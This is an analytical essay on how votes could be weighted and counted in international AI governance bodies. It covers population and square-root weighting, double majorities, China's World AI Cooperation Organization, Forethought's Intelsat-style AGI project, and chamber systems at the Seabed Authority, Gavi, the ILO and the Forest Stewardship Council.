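Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi rejected the coin-toss assumption in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). Voters follow the same news, live through the same recessions and respond to the same campaigns, so their votes are correlated. In the 2020 American presidential election, Joe Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 percentage points. If the roughly 158 million votes had been independent coin tosses, the margin would typically have been under a hundredth of a point.

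Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the assumption on American and European elections. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Penrose assumed. This could happen if one side's support is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. With a million voters there are 200,000 possible totals in that range, and with 100 million there are 20 million, so an exact tie is 100 times less likely in the larger country. Weights in proportion to population would then be fair.

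Penrose's square-root rule assumes that people vote independently, and the evidence is against this. A defender can reply, as Felsenthal and Machover do for voting power in general, that a charter should not depend on how people happen to vote now, but independence is also an assumption about how people vote. In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson show that the best weights depend on how opinions cluster. If people think alike within towns of 10,000, a bigger country has more towns whose differences partly cancel out, so square-root weights are right. If every country has the same few camps, whatever its size, the weights should follow population.

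Square-root weights also give a population more votes if it is divided among several countries. A country that split into four equal parts would double its total votes. The 27 EU members have fewer than a third of India's people, but together they would hold about 11 per cent of the votes, more than India and China combined. If the EU governments voted as a bloc on AI, they would be the most powerful group in the body under a rule meant to restrain large states.

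Governments usually judge voting formulas by what they would gain. In the 2007 negotiations over the EU's Lisbon Treaty, Poland campaigned for votes weighted by the square root of population and lost. The formula would have cut Germany's voting weight from more than twice Poland's to about one and a half times.

### Requiring two majorities

The delegates who wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 debated all three bases for votes. The Virginia Plan, which large states favoured, would have based representation in both houses of Congress on financial contributions or free population. The New Jersey Plan kept one vote per state. The Connecticut Compromise passed by five states to four, with one divided. Under it, population determines a state's seats in the House of Representatives, every state has two seats in the Senate, and a bill has to pass both houses.

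Today the nine largest states hold 221 of the 435 House seats, enough for a majority. The 26 smallest, with under a fifth of the population, hold 52 of the 100 Senate seats. Neither group can pass a law without support from the other, but either can block one if its members vote together. The equal vote in the Senate is also very hard to change, because the Constitution bars taking it from any state that doesn't consent.

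The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments vote, counts support by both country and population. A proposal from the European Commission normally needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the members (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. When the proposal comes from elsewhere, the required share of members usually rises to 72 per cent, or 20 members. To protect small states, at least four members must oppose a proposal to block it on population grounds.

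According to Eurostat, on 1 January 2025 Germany had 18.6 per cent of the EU's population, France 15.2 per cent and Italy 13.1 per cent. Together they had 46.9 per cent, well above the 35 per cent that would otherwise defeat a proposal. If these three vote no and the other 24 members vote yes, the proposal still passes, because only three members oppose it.

The three largest states need only one more member to block a proposal, and it could be Malta, which has 0.1 per cent of the EU's population. The 13 smallest members can also block a proposal, despite having less than 10 per cent of the population, because the 14 others are too few to pass it. The double majority makes it hard for either large or small states to control the Council, but it lets both block proposals.

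A world AI body with the same rule would need 107 of 193 countries and 65 per cent of the population to pass a proposal. India and China together have almost exactly 35 per cent, and with the United States they have 39.2 per cent. Under the four-member condition, those three would need one more country to block a proposal. The 87 smallest countries, with about 2.4 per cent of the world's people, could also block one because of how many countries they are. If safety rules need regular renewal, such a bloc could stop them from being renewed, and an outside interest might finance it.

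### When governments cast their people's votes

Weighting votes by population is less democratic than it sounds, because in most international bodies a government casts all of its country's votes. India's government would cast the country's entire 17.8 per cent share, even though the Bharatiya Janata Party, which leads that government, won about 37 per cent of the vote in 2024.

When votes are weighted by population, a policy could in the extreme case pass with the support of about a quarter of the world's population. This would happen if the seven largest countries outvoted all the others and each of their governments represented the views of barely half its people. Equal votes and contribution weights have the same problem, but only population weights are meant to represent people in proportion to their numbers.

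The claim is weakest if the people never chose their government. China's voters cannot replace their national leaders in a competitive election, yet in a world body with votes allocated by population, the Communist Party leadership would in practice control 17.2 per cent of the votes. This rule gives the rulers of larger countries more votes, whether or not they are accountable to their people.

Until the Civil War, the United States counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards a state's seats in the House. They had no vote, so the extra seats increased the power of the people who held them in slavery.

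Penrose's rule gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. It assumes that the representative follows the majority in a national vote. Without such a vote, a citizen has no chance of casting the deciding ballot, whatever the country's population, and the rule has no justification. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's defence of weighting votes by population also depends on elections.

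Founders could give unelected governments fewer votes, but whoever decided which governments qualify could use that power against rivals. China would have little reason to join on those terms. Direct elections avoid some of these problems. German citizens elect 96 members of the European Parliament and Maltese citizens elect six, so members from one country can vote on opposite sides. A world assembly would still depend on each government to hold honest elections for its own seats.

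### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2026, China founded an intergovernmental AI body that does not weight votes by population or money. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its stated aims include international cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. A draft that Kazakhstan published for consultation limits the cooperation to civilian uses, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*.

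Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia. The full list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) does not include the United States, India or any EU member.

Article 7 of the WAICO agreement sets the Council's voting rule (analysed in Magliveras, 2026). The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of the member states attend. It must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, so each member's vote counts equally.

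With 29 members, the quorum is 20. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision at that quorum, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision strictly needs 14, which is still less than half of the membership. The number could be lower if abstentions do not count as voting, as is common in international organisations. When all 29 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes, so ten members can block it. Ten members can also stop any decision by staying away, because the Council then lacks a quorum.

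Equal voting gives China very little formal power, with one vote in 29 (3.4 per cent). Weighting votes by population would give it nearly half, enough to block on its own any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. Equal voting also means that the 14 smallest founders could in principle pass a decision at a poorly attended meeting, although they have only about 5 per cent of the founders' combined population.

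China has other sources of influence, however. It proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the official treaty documents. It has also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. The training may be useful in its own right, and there is no evidence that China has asked for votes in return. But such benefits could win the support of many WAICO members, and under equal voting each of their votes counts as much as Russia's or Brazil's.

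The rules for sharing costs are less clear than the voting rules. Xinhua's report on the signing gave no budget or scale of contributions. If China pays most of the costs, it could gain influence as the main funder without having extra votes. If members split the costs equally, Lesotho would struggle to pay a share that China could easily afford. The cost rule may therefore matter more than the voting rule for judging whether China could capture WAICO.

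Membership is still changing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to its foreign ministry in Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it and may have confused the two.

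If all 38 signatories become members, the quorum will be 26, and 18 votes could pass a proposal. If the organisation starts with only ten members, the quorum will be seven, and five votes could be enough. The first few members may therefore be able to settle procedures that also apply to later members. Those procedures matter because, as Magliveras notes, the agreement gives few details about the chairperson's powers. If the chair could declare that efforts at consensus had failed, the chair would decide when a minority can no longer block a proposal.

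WAICO is outside the UN system, although its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) propose a framework centred on the UN in which countries at different stages of development have a say. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, and the listed contributors include people from the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

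Even if every country has a seat, their votes can be weighted differently. If WAICO kept its voting rule and admitted all 193 UN members, the quorum would be 129 and as few as 86 votes could pass a proposal. The 86 least populous countries together have less than 3 per cent of the world's people. Wider membership would bring in the United States and India, but each would have the same vote as Tuvalu.

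## The Intelsat plan for AGI: how far one country's majority can be checked

WAICO gives every member one vote, including the most powerful. The opposite approach is to offer the leading country a majority so that it joins, but limit what it can do with that majority. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began this way in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically relevant work as well as the most capable people.

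### What Intelsat's numbers did

Each Intelsat member had votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid. Negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. According to the annex in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had 61 votes out of 100, 15 European states together had 30.5, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5. Comsat, a private company that the US government had set up, cast the American votes and also managed the satellite system.

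The governing committee had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could pass or block any of them regardless of how the other members voted.

On 14 listed matters, a decision needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 more. The list included the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches, the committee's rules of procedure and Comsat's pay as manager. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5 of the 12.5 votes, so the United States needed at least four European votes. The European states could therefore block a decision by voting together. But Britain had 8.4 votes, and France and Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of these three could supply the four votes by siding with the United States.

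If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for some of the listed matters: the type of satellite for global coverage, and budget items, contracts and launches in the first phases of the programme. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with all three the United States could act without any European support. Europe could then only delay these decisions for two months, unless one of the three sided with it.

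When new members joined, existing members' quotas shrank in proportion, but newcomers could receive no more than 17 per cent of the votes in total. The United States started with 61 per cent, so its share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83) and it could never lose its majority under the interim agreement. Forethought puts the starting share at 60.1 per cent, which must be a mistake, since the same dilution would have taken it below half.

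The cap helped Europe much less. The 12.5 rule did not change as membership grew, and newcomers' votes counted towards it. Once newcomers held about 4.4 per cent, they and the three non-European allies together had 12.5 votes, so the United States no longer needed Europe even on the listed matters. At the full 17 per cent, the two groups would have had about 24 votes. Europe's influence then depended on whether new members preferred its position to the American one.

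It is hard to tell how much these rules constrained the United States in practice, because the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. Members may have agreed, or some may have given in because they saw that they would lose a vote.

### Why the United States accepted a lower share

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. It chose a joint one mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, and because it did not want the telephone company AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. It also wanted an agreement quickly. European governments considered a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained together instead. In March 1964 the State Department's legal adviser, Chayes, reported that Comsat wanted to negotiate with countries one at a time and that this might not be possible (*Memorandum From the Legal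 Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*).

The Europeans' main gain was a promise to renegotiate. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in return for control over the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. When talks on permanent rules began in 1969, Intelsat had nearly 70 members. An interviewee told the COMSAT History Project that these members wanted an international organisation rather than one the United States dominated.

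Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1971, which took effect in 1973, barred any governor on the board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much the governor's country used the satellites. The other governors shared any excess equally. If the United States was due 52 per cent on a board of 21, for example, each of the other 20 governors would gain 0.6 percentage points. That would more than double the vote of a governor with 0.5 per cent but make little difference to one with 10 per cent.

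A substantive decision then needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. The United States held 40 per cent, so it needed another 26.7 percentage points from at least three other governors. European governments therefore had a say in every substantive decision, rather than in only 14 kinds, though they shared it with all the other members. The United States also lost its guaranteed veto, because a measure could pass with the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 21 governors, 18 could outvote the United States and two allies.

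### The proposal for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the interim agreement to AI. The paper calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI" and describes it as unfinished, with details that are almost certainly wrong. Governments would jointly fund the project, hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and stop anyone in their countries from training the most advanced models outside the project.

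Five of the nine proposed founding members belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are essential to making advanced chips. The plan leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, to improve the chance that China will join later as a non-founding member.

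Votes would follow equity, which also entitles its holders to a share of the profits:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them, or just under 2 per cent each if they divided it equally.
- The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, which have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. It would divide half of this equally between countries and half by population.
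- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote.

The reserved equity would give most countries very little. If all 193 UN members qualified, each would receive about 0.03 per cent from the half divided equally among countries. India would receive about 0.9 per cent in total. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors, so India would have to buy equity to get one.

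A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what values and limits it must have, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and whether to amend the treaty.

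### When 52 per cent becomes two-thirds

If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 per cent, would be 14.7 points short of the two-thirds requirement. But companies' shares carry no votes, and the proposal does not explain whether they count in the total, so the requirement may be a weaker check on the United States than that gap suggests.

Suppose only voting equity counts. If companies buy all of the 23 per cent, 77 points carry votes. The United States has 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent, so it can meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It reaches exactly two-thirds when 22 points carry no vote, because 52 is two-thirds of 78.

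Unsold equity would have the same effect. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, so much of it might be unsold when the board took its first major decisions. The United States would again have 67.5 per cent, unless the charter counted unsold shares or adjusted the American holding at each stage.

The reserved 10 per cent may not carry votes. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix would give non-members in good standing a share of profits, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If countries holding the reserved equity must join to vote, companies need to own only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds of the votes.

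| Equity that carries no vote | US share of the votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 10 points (the reserved equity) | 57.8% | 8 |
| 22 points | 66.7% | 0 |
| 23 points (all the equity for sale) | 67.5% | 0 |
| 33 points (both) | 77.6% | 0 |

The first reading gives the United States full control of the equity vote. On the other reading, two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries a vote, so the United States always needs another 14.7 points. If companies owned the whole 23 per cent and the reserved equity carried no votes, the only other voters would be the eight founders, with 15 points between them. A major decision would need almost all of those points, so any founder with more than a third of a point, potentially including Australia, could block it.

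Parts of the proposal support each reading. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the "vote share", which most naturally means a share of the votes that members can actually cast. But the summary gives the United States 52 per cent of votes, which is true only if all equity counts, or if countries buy all the equity on sale and the reserved equity also carries votes. The proposal was probably not written with this case in mind, and a final treaty could settle the question in a sentence.

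Denying votes to companies is meant to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. It also removes one direct route for AI developers to capture the board. Under the first reading, though, each share a company buys raises the American percentage of the vote, so a rule that limits developers strengthens the United States. The timing of equity sales is not on the list of major decisions either, so the United States could apparently use its simple majority to delay sales that would dilute its vote. Excluding a country willing to invest and follow the rules, however, would be a major decision.

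Intelsat's interim rule avoided this problem. It required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more, so that member always needed support from at least one other, however large its share became. Intelsat's later 40 per cent cap would also work here if the charter applied it after removing non-voting shares.

### Six founders out of nine

If the United States has two-thirds of the votes, the founders' condition is the only check left in the voting rules. Two-thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block a major decision. When all equity carries votes, the United States could block a major decision alone, because the others hold at most 48 per cent of the equity and can't reach two-thirds without it. Each ally would need three partners to block one.

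The United States and its four Five Eyes allies would make up five founders, one fewer than the United States needs. It would also need at least one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which could block it by acting together. This constrains the United States if the four act independently of it. But several of them depend on it for their defence, and pressure on one government might be enough to break the bloc, just as Britain, France or Germany could break the European bloc at Intelsat.

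Countries outside the founding group would have much less protection. Even if they bought all the equity on sale and could vote with the reserved 10 per cent, they would have 33 per cent of the vote, and blocking a two-thirds majority takes more than 33.3 per cent. The nine founders could therefore pass any major decision even if every other country opposed it, including a decision that a country was no longer in good standing.

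The founders' condition appears in the proposal's summary and detailed table but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions. If governments signed that text and counted only voting equity, the United States could choose the developer, approve a deployment and amend the treaty without any ally's support. The omission is probably a drafting error, but anyone who adapts the draft should correct it.

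### Decisions that escape the list

The United States controls every decision not on the list of major decisions, so that list matters as much as the voting threshold. The draft requires a two-thirds vote on a safety policy for development, but not on individual training runs. It also lists deployment without defining it, so the United States might argue that using a new model internally to speed up the project's own research is not deployment, and approve that use alone. Internal use could be very consequential because the project intends to go on from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

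Intelsat's list included budgets, launch arrangements and rules of procedure, none of which the AGI draft lists as major decisions. Under the 1971 agreement, the chairman also settled disputes over whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule the decision. The AGI draft has no such provision. If a dispute over what counts as major were treated as an ordinary decision, the country with 52 per cent could decide when it needed its allies' consent.

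### Why the votes need physical backing

A country that hosts the project's data centres can ignore a vote it loses. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, and American companies would probably do much of the development. After the project created AGI, a US government could send officials into the data centres, take over the models and dismiss the board. The other founders could still vote, but nobody would carry out their decisions.

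Intelsat's members had some protection against this because a global telephone network needs ground stations in many countries. Governments could refuse to build the stations or to let Americans build them. But a country that controls AGI could run it at home and gain much of the military and economic benefit without anyone else's help. The allies therefore need another way to stop the host, and the proposal suggests two.

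The first is to encrypt the model weights and divide control of them between the founders, so that only two-thirds of the founders together can decrypt them. The author mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method from 1979 that can split the decryption key in this way. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The designer chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line and reveal the 7, while one point is compatible with any key. For six founders out of nine, the designer uses a curve that six points determine:

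y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which knowing five points gives no information about the key. The United States would then need five other founders to decrypt a stored model, the same number it needs for a major decision.

Split weights protect a model in storage much better than one in use. Chips have to use the weights to train or run a model, so once six founders have released the key, a host that controls the building may be able to copy the weights. Even if the host never gets them, it may still have the chips and engineers to train another model. The author proposes split weights only if they prove technically feasible.

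The second check is a set of kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding members would have access to. The proposal does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If so, any of the nine founders could shut the project down, or threaten to do so over an unrelated dispute. If several leaders had to act together, one reckless government would be less dangerous, but the United States would have more time to prevent a shutdown.

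A shutdown switch that sends a stop signal is useless if the host cuts the connection first. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission would be harder to seize, although engineers with unlimited access to the hardware might eventually bypass this requirement.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, says in a footnote that the United States could plausibly refuse kill switches. It offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies could destroy about 22 per cent of the chips, leaving the United States with the other 78 per cent. This protest would be costly but might not stop the United States from continuing alone.

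Both checks give the allies ways to stop the United States, but no way to make it share the profits, follow a safety policy or deploy a model that the board has approved. The checks also add to the risk of sabotage, because an attacker who stole one leader's access to a kill switch might be able to shut down the project.

Some founders also have economic leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are currently needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government could threaten to withhold them. Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. The threat would therefore be more useful during treaty negotiations than after AGI existed, when a seizure would be most tempting.

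### The case for accepting American dominance

The paper supports a 52 per cent share for the United States because, it argues, the country already leads in AI, the project would fail without American participation, and the United States would refuse to join with less influence. It does not claim that the share is fair. Without the project, the United States would probably dominate AGI anyway, through a government programme, private companies or a partnership of the two, so even a weak allied check would be an improvement.

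On this view, most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on developing AGI, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without losing to a competitor, and from checks on the leading country, which would make it harder for that country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. The United States would handle daily business, which should make the project quicker to run and easier for the United States to accept.

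The author also expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than any one of them, because each country would fear losing power to the others and so insist on safeguards. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. This reasoning supports requiring several governments to agree, but it gives little reassurance about ordinary decisions, on which one government has a majority.

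The plan's attractions for the United States include shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold equipment or close their markets to American AI. The author admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. Allies that turned down a minority share could end up with none.

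### Doubts and criticisms

The author calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and defends it only as perhaps the best feasible arrangement. The project might concentrate power more than regulated private development would, and make that power easier to abuse. It might also be slower than a purely American project and give spies more people to steal secrets from. A project led by the UN would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

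In footnotes to the newsletter version, the author is more hesitant about the proposal than when first writing it. This is partly because the author now thinks it more likely that AI speeding up AI research through better software alone will have fairly muted effects. The author also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a government monopoly. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

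Others have published little criticism of the plan. One reader of the newsletter asked whether the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, could host the project. The OECD normally decides by consensus, so under its usual rules the United States would lose its majority and every member would have a veto. The United States would then have less reason to join.

The more serious objections come from Forethought's own comparison with satellites. AGI matters much more militarily than satellites did, which gives the United States more reason to withhold technology from its partners. Private companies also own most of the chips and do most of the leading research, whereas the US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets.

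Intelsat's permanent limits also depended on a second negotiation, which the United States expected to enter with a smaller lead. Under the AGI draft, permanent arrangements are also due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the United States' lead grew after AGI, its allies would have less bargaining power in those talks than when they first signed. They would therefore have more reason than the Europeans did in 1964 to insist on a cap in the first treaty.

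## Reserved seats and separate chambers for stakeholder groups

The plan for an Intelsat-style AGI project counts the votes of its nine founders separately from the equity vote. A governance body can also count the votes of stakeholder groups, such as developers and the public, separately. If it reserves seats for a group but counts all votes together, the group's members can see the papers, question the staff and make proposals, but the other members can outvote them. If the group has its own chamber, it can also veto decisions.

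Suppose the 15-seat board is split into three five-seat chambers, one each for developers, governments and public members, and a proposal needs three votes in each chamber. Passing a proposal then takes nine votes instead of eight. Blocking one takes three votes from the same chamber instead of eight from anywhere on the board.

The nine votes must also include three from each group. Five developers who vote together used to need any three other members, but now need three government members and three public members. The table shows how often a developers' bloc gets the result it wants if the other ten members vote at random.

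| Rule on the 15-seat board | Votes to pass | Fewest votes to block | Proposals that pass if developers support them | Proposals that pass if developers oppose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 | 8 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Two-thirds majority | 10 | 6 | 62.3% | 0.1% |
| Majority in each of three chambers | 9 | 3 | 25% | 0% |

Separate chambers protect the board from control by developers much better than a two-thirds rule does. But they also let any three of the five developers block any decision.

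When members abstain, the outcome can depend on whether every chamber must approve a proposal or merely not oppose it. Suppose that in a chamber of five developers, two oppose a safety rule and three abstain, while the body's other ten members support it. The safety rule fails if every chamber must approve it by a majority of its members. It passes if the charter only requires that no chamber oppose it by such a majority, because two of five is not a majority. The second requirement also stops a group from blocking decisions by staying away.

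### The Seabed Authority's four chambers

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), the deep-sea mining regulator, has chambers of this kind in its Council of 36 states. The voting rules appear in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), an unofficial text of the treaty that amended the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Council consists of:

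- four large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed
- four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same metals
- six developing states with special interests, such as islands, landlocked countries and countries with large populations
- 18 states chosen to give the Council a fair geographical balance.

On the International Seabed Authority's Council, consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber. The developing states in the other two groups together form a fourth. Forethought gives this chamber 24 members, but developed states hold four of the 18 geographical seats in 2026. They are Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, according to the membership list on the Authority's page *The Council*. The developing chamber therefore has 20 members, and the four developed states belong to no chamber.

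The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it can't, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Forethought says at one point that all four blocs must vote in favour, which is stricter than the treaty's rule. Blocking a decision takes three members in a chamber of four, since an even split is not a majority, and 11 of the 20 in the chamber of developing countries. Without chambers, it would take 13 of the Council's 36 members.

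Three members of the consumer, investor or exporter chamber can therefore stop a new environmental rule with 8.3 per cent of the Council's votes. Two might be enough if another member abstains, because the treaty does not specify whether "a majority" means a majority of all the chamber's members or only of those who vote.

The Council must also base any decision that involves money on recommendations from a 15-member Finance Committee. The committee decides matters of substance by consensus, so one member can hold up a recommendation.

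### When two states can save a mining plan

The voting rule is reversed for mining applications. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts whom the Council elects, examines the applicant's plan and votes by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan takes effect.

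Two members of a four-state chamber can stop the Council from rejecting a recommended plan, even if the other 34 members oppose it, because a two-two split is not a majority for rejection. In 2026 the investor chamber consists of France and Germany, which have called for a ban or a pause on deep-sea mining, and India and South Korea, which have not. If each state voted in line with its stance on mining, the chamber would split evenly and the plan would not be rejected.

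Opponents of mining can't rely on blocking the rules either. Once a state whose company wants to mine asks for rules, the Council has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, the treaty directs it to "consider and provisionally approve" the plan under whatever norms exist. Governments disagree about how far this obliges the Council to approve. Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), a non-profit that campaigns for ocean conservation, warned about the combined effect of the two provisions when a member state announced plans to sponsor an application before the rules were ready.

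The Council has worked on its mining code since 2014 and again failed to finish it in July 2026, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. At the same meeting, it extended three exploration contracts, as the Commission had recommended, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). One contractor is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Another subsidiary of the firm is asking the United States, which is not an ISA member, for permission to mine many of the same areas.

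That extension is weak evidence of capture, although Greenpeace called it a dangerous precedent. The treaty requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to comply but could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. France and Germany accepted the extension on condition that it did not prejudge a separate inquiry into the company's compliance. The voting rules matter more for a future mining application, because the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause could stop a recommended plan only if opponents had a majority in every chamber.

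An AI body could make the same mistake if it combined chambers with automatic approval. Suppose the technical staff of the 15-seat board recommend releasing a new model, and rejecting the recommendation requires a majority in all three chambers. Three developers could then secure the release even if the other 12 members voted against it.

Groups also have a reason to keep decisions in the organ where they have a veto. In 2024 Chile asked the ISA's Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, to take up a policy on protecting marine life. China, Saudi Arabia, the African group and others argued that the Council should decide, and Chile withdrew the draft. Some of them also complained that the draft was unclear, so they may have opposed it only partly to protect a veto.

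### Gavi, the ILO and the Forest Stewardship Council

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, reserves seats but has no separate chambers. According to Gavi, its Board has 18 seats for representatives of institutions and constituencies, nine for unaffiliated individuals and one for the chief executive. The chief executive has no vote, so the representatives hold two-thirds of the 27 votes.

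Donor governments have five of the 18 representative seats, and recipient governments have another five. The World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes have one each. Vaccine makers have two, one for industrialised countries and one for developing countries. Forethought lists only one industry seat, which would make the total 17.

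If Gavi's Board can't reach consensus, it decides by majority, which takes 14 votes when everyone votes. The two vaccine makers on the Board can argue for their interests at its meetings, but they need 12 other members to vote with them to pass or block anything.

Money still influences who holds the donor seats. Donors divide their five seats according to how much each has pledged for the current funding period, a Gavi spokesperson told Devex's *Scoop*. The United States lost its seat after withholding funding. Countries that receive vaccines have as many votes as donors, but Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026) records their requests for stronger representation on the Board, more leadership posts on its committees and greater diversity among the unaffiliated members.

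Katerini Storeng's *The GAVI Alliance and the "Gates approach" to health system strengthening* (2014) draws on interviews to describe how the Gates Foundation, a major funder with one seat, pushed Gavi towards narrow programmes with measurable results. Interviews can't separate the effect of the seat from that of the money, but one vote in 27 is unlikely to explain the Foundation's influence.

The Governing Body of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has 56 regular members: 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. If everyone votes, a majority is 29, so governments voting together need one more vote, as do employers and workers voting together.

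At the ILO's annual conference, each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker, and each delegate votes individually. Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers have a quarter of the votes, so they can't block a convention alone, but they can if just over a sixth of the government delegates vote with them.

A group with seats but no veto can be outvoted, as the employers' group at the ILO was in a dispute about strikes. Since 2012 the employers have contested the view that the ILO's main convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. In November 2023 the Governing Body voted, over their objection, to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. If the employers had been a separate chamber with a veto, they could have blocked the request.

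The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into economic, environmental and social chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, and a motion needs a majority in all three. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the "North") have half of the votes and members from poorer countries (the "South") have the other half. Northern members of the economic chamber hold a sixth of all votes, but they can block a motion if they vote together, since the chamber can't reach a majority without them.

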